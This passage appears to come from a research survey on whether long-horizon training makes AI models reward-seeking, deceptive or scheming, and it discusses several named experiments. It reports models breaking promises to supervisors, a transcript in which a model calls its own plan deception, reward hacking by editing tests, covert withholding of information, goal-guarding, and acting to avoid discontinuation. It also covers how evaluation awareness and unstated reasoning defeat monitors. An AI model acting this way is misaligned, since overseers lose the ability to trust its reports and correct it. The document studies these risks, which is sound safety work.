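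They first wrote thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, which state that OpenAI's grader prefers one style of code and that OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. A second set swaps the two preferences. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set, gave both copies the same coding tasks, and counted how often each used the style in question. Let $p$ be how often the model uses the style when it believes that the grader wants it and the leadership doesn't, and $q$ how often it does so when it believes the reverse. The measure is the difference between the two log-odds:

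$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}-\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

A positive result means that the model sides with the grader.

Experiments that test whom a model is trying to please need to describe the parties as having opposite preferences, so that the model can't infer one party's preference from another's. In early experiments, Højmark and colleagues told models about only one party's preference. A model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a coding style, concluded that the leadership must favour it too, and adopted it.

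The method was tested on three models, each trained to please either the grader, the users or the leadership. It mostly identified whom each model had been trained to please. The exception was the model trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

Four checkpoints from the reinforcement learning that produced OpenAI's o3, without safety training, were compared on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as users against leadership, changed much less, so the later models weren't just more responsive to documents in general.

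The clearest result was about honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then could not finish the task without it. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finished tasks and leaders who want honesty. The other set described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want finished tasks.

| Checkpoint | Broke promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke promise: grader rewards honesty |
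|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as it did after reading the ones about finishing tasks, so those documents changed little. Most of the gap between the two versions comes from the drop in promise-breaking once the model believed that the grader rewarded honesty. An experimenter who ran only the honesty version might have concluded that the late model was more honest than the early one.

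The researchers also compared gpt-oss-120b with a version that Redwood Research had trained, by reinforcement learning, on coding tasks it could pass by editing the tests. On short tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 33 percentage points for the original model and 86 for the reward-hacking version. For Kimi K2.5, the figures were 2 and 15. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the reward-hacking models seem to have learned something broader than that. However, the comparison did not include a third model trained on the same tasks with the tests protected, so some of the difference may come from practice on graded coding tasks rather than from hacking.

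Another explanation is that the late o3 model treats rewards as the best guide to what its developer really wants. An employee whose company praises honesty but pays only for finished work might reason the same way. In one transcript, though, the model called its plan "explicit deception" and went ahead. The researchers chose that transcript for its clarity, so it doesn't show how common such reasoning is.

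Højmark and colleagues' measure can't separate a model that values reward for its own sake from one that seeks reward to protect some other goal, because both do what they think the grader wants. Their evidence also comes from one training run and mostly short tasks. Nobody has yet used the method to compare horizons, but it would fit the earlier feedback-timing protocol. That protocol produces 20 models, so testing each with both sets of documents would take 40 more fine-tuning runs.

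### Does training on long tasks reward resource-seeking?

Apollo Research's *We Need a Science of Scheming* (2026) argues that training on long tasks will reward resource-seeking and deception by default. Long, difficult tasks give an agent chances to gather resources, misrepresent information or get around rules. Training reinforces these strategies when they lead to reward, as they can by improving results. Resources are also more useful in longer tasks, such as months of research, than in a 20-minute coding task.

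The strategy-share rule shows how this could happen. Suppose the booking agent can ask for full access to the traveller's email before it starts. Asking takes two extra steps, each with a 95% chance of success, but raises the chance of success on each later step from 95% to 97%. On a five-step task, the pass rate is 77% whether the agent asks or not. On a 50-step task, it is 20% if the agent asks and 8% if it doesn't, so each round of expert iteration multiplies the odds of asking by about 2.6. An agent that initially asks in 5% of rollouts would ask in 47% after three rounds of training on long tasks, but still in about 5% after three rounds on short ones.

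However, the argument holds only if the strategy appears among the rollouts, its benefits outweigh the steps it uses, and the filter lets it through. If the developer rejected two-thirds of the rollouts in which the agent asked for email access, asking would become less common even on the 50-step task. Apollo Research expects such oversight to be imperfect and to favour misconduct that it can't detect. That seems likely, but Apollo offers only an argument for it and reports no experiment that varies the horizon. The results in earlier sections are mixed. Williams and colleagues found no significant increase in harm with conversations of up to ten steps, and later feedback made Liang and colleagues' chatbots more honest.

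Even if the argument is right, an agent that often asks for email access may not want access for its own sake. To test this, an experimenter could tell the agent that its instructions already contain everything relevant from the inbox. If the agent asks because the information helps, it should stop. If it keeps asking, it has either a fixed habit or some other use for the access, and the experimenter would have to look at what it does with the inbox to tell which.

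### Goals that outlast the episode

Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* examines goals that training doesn't reward directly. Training on longer episodes pushes a model to plan for later consequences, and a goal that helps it do so may have no time limit. If the goal doesn't reduce reward within the episode, training won't push the model to limit it to the episode. Longer episodes could therefore make goals that extend beyond the episode more likely, even though nothing that happens after the episode affects the reward.

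The first step is open to doubt because an agent can complete a long task without a long-term goal. An agent that fills in a large Sudoku one cell at a time needs no aim beyond the next cell. The step is more plausible for booking tasks, where changing prices and cancelled flights make it harder to rely on a routine.

Lengthening the episode also changes which goals count as beyond-episode. If the developer scores the agent at the confirmation page, caring about whether the traveller gets home is a beyond-episode goal, but it falls within the episode if the score comes after the trip. A beyond-episode goal would then have to concern something later still, such as the traveller's next holiday. It isn't obvious that a longer episode makes such a goal more likely.

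The claim that training leaves such goals alone is the most secure step in the argument, at least for expert iteration. If two versions of the agent have different goals but pass equally often, the filter keeps the same share of each version's rollouts, so it doesn't favour the longer-lasting goal. The argument therefore depends on how fine-tuning generalises from the kept rollouts, which no experiment described here has measured for goals of this kind.

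A related debate in 2026 concerns models that do pursue reward. An *on-episode* reward seeker pursues only a high score on the current attempt, so its goal doesn't depend on whether the developer ever releases it. A *beyond-episode* reward seeker also pursues high scores on later attempts or for other copies of itself. This kind is more worrying because it would have a reason to hide an exploit from the developer so that later copies could still use it.

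Those who expect on-episode reward seekers point out that caring about other attempts can reduce an agent's reward on the current one. Suppose the booking agent can spend a step leaving a note in a shared account that shows later rollouts how to fool the checker, but losing that step lowers its own pass rate from 60% to 55%. Later rollouts can use the note whether or not they leave one themselves, so it gives note-leavers no advantage. Each round then multiplies the odds of leaving a note by about 0.92 (55/60), and a habit found in 5% of rollouts falls to 3.9% after three rounds. This decline is slow, and the agent might also learn to stop leaving notes during training while keeping its wider aim, a strategy known as *goal-guarding*.

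Text about AI usually treats all copies of a model as one character with one name, so a model that learns to seek reward may start out seeking it for every copy. If rollouts can't affect one another, as in most expert iteration, this wider aim doesn't lower a rollout's score, and the filter can't remove it. Developers may even select for this aim by accident, because a model that wants to remain in use has a reason to look good when they inspect it.

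Each argument seems reasonable for a different kind of training. Selection favours the narrow aim when rollouts share accounts or work on the same project. When rollouts are isolated, the outcome depends mostly on what the model's concept of itself includes, which behaviour on the training tasks can't reveal.

A model gives evidence of a beyond-episode goal only when it gives something up now for a later effect. Apollo Research's October 2026 piece, *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, is on this subject. A model has to consider how its actions in training shape its later behaviour before it can deliberately goal-guard, but it could also consider this without caring what it becomes.

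*Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) tries to separate motives by changing the incentives. It gives models choices that affect another party, such as whether that party will be discontinued, and varies whether anyone else can see the choice. GLM 5.3 acted to prevent discontinuation about as often in public as in the baseline setting, so reputation doesn't seem to explain that behaviour. But when its actions were public, it gave more credits and better tasks to models unlike itself, which looks strategic. Because it responded to incentives on some choices but not others, a single label for its motives would be misleading. An experimenter could adapt this design to the booking agent's notes by varying whether the next reader is a copy of the agent, a different model or nobody.

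### When the model recognises the test

All of these tests become less reliable if the model knows it is being tested. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) notes that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. When Apollo Research tested Meta's Muse Spark in May 2026, the model showed the highest rate of evaluation awareness Apollo had seen, according to its research overview, *A Science of Scheming*.

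OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes training, carried out with Apollo Research, that cut o3's rate of covert actions, meaning deliberately withholding or distorting information, from 13% to 0.4%. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed remarks about being tested from the models' reasoning, and rarer when they added such remarks, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment*. Part of the improvement may therefore be better behaviour under observation.

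Højmark and colleagues ran into the same problem when they stated the grader's preference in the prompt. Some models treated the statement as a trap and sided with the users or the leadership because they predicted that the test would reward that. Placing the belief in training documents is meant to avoid this, but the researchers doubt that it will keep working if later models learn to detect that someone has changed their beliefs.

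A model's written reasoning can't establish its motives, because the model may act on a thought that it never writes down. When Højmark and colleagues tested two o3 checkpoints for reward-seeking, 30–32% of the transcripts contained explicit reasoning about graders, but 39–42% ended in an action aimed at the grader. Tests of a model's internal representations can help, though few teams can run them on a large model. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represented more and less hackable environments differently, and that suppressing its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward.

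Expert iteration can make an agent's reasoning less informative, because it trains on the reasoning in every rollout it keeps. Suppose 100 rollouts fool the checker, and the agent explains the trick in 90 of them. A developer who discards those 90 but misses the other 10 will train the agent on 10 examples in which it cheats without mentioning it. It is safer to use the reasoning to find the exploit, repair the checker, and then rescore all the rollouts.

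Awareness of being tested can also distort a comparison of horizons, since a longer attempt gives the agent more chances to notice that a website is fake. Suppose agents from both arms cheat in 20% of rollouts when they don't suspect a test and in 5% when they do. If the short-horizon agent suspects a test in 20% of rollouts and the long-horizon agent in 60%, the short-horizon agent will cheat in 17% of rollouts and the long-horizon agent in 11%. The longer horizon would appear to have made the agent more honest, although both would cheat equally often with real travellers. Editing suspicion out of the reasoning in both arms should narrow the gap, but only to the extent that the agents stated their suspicions there.
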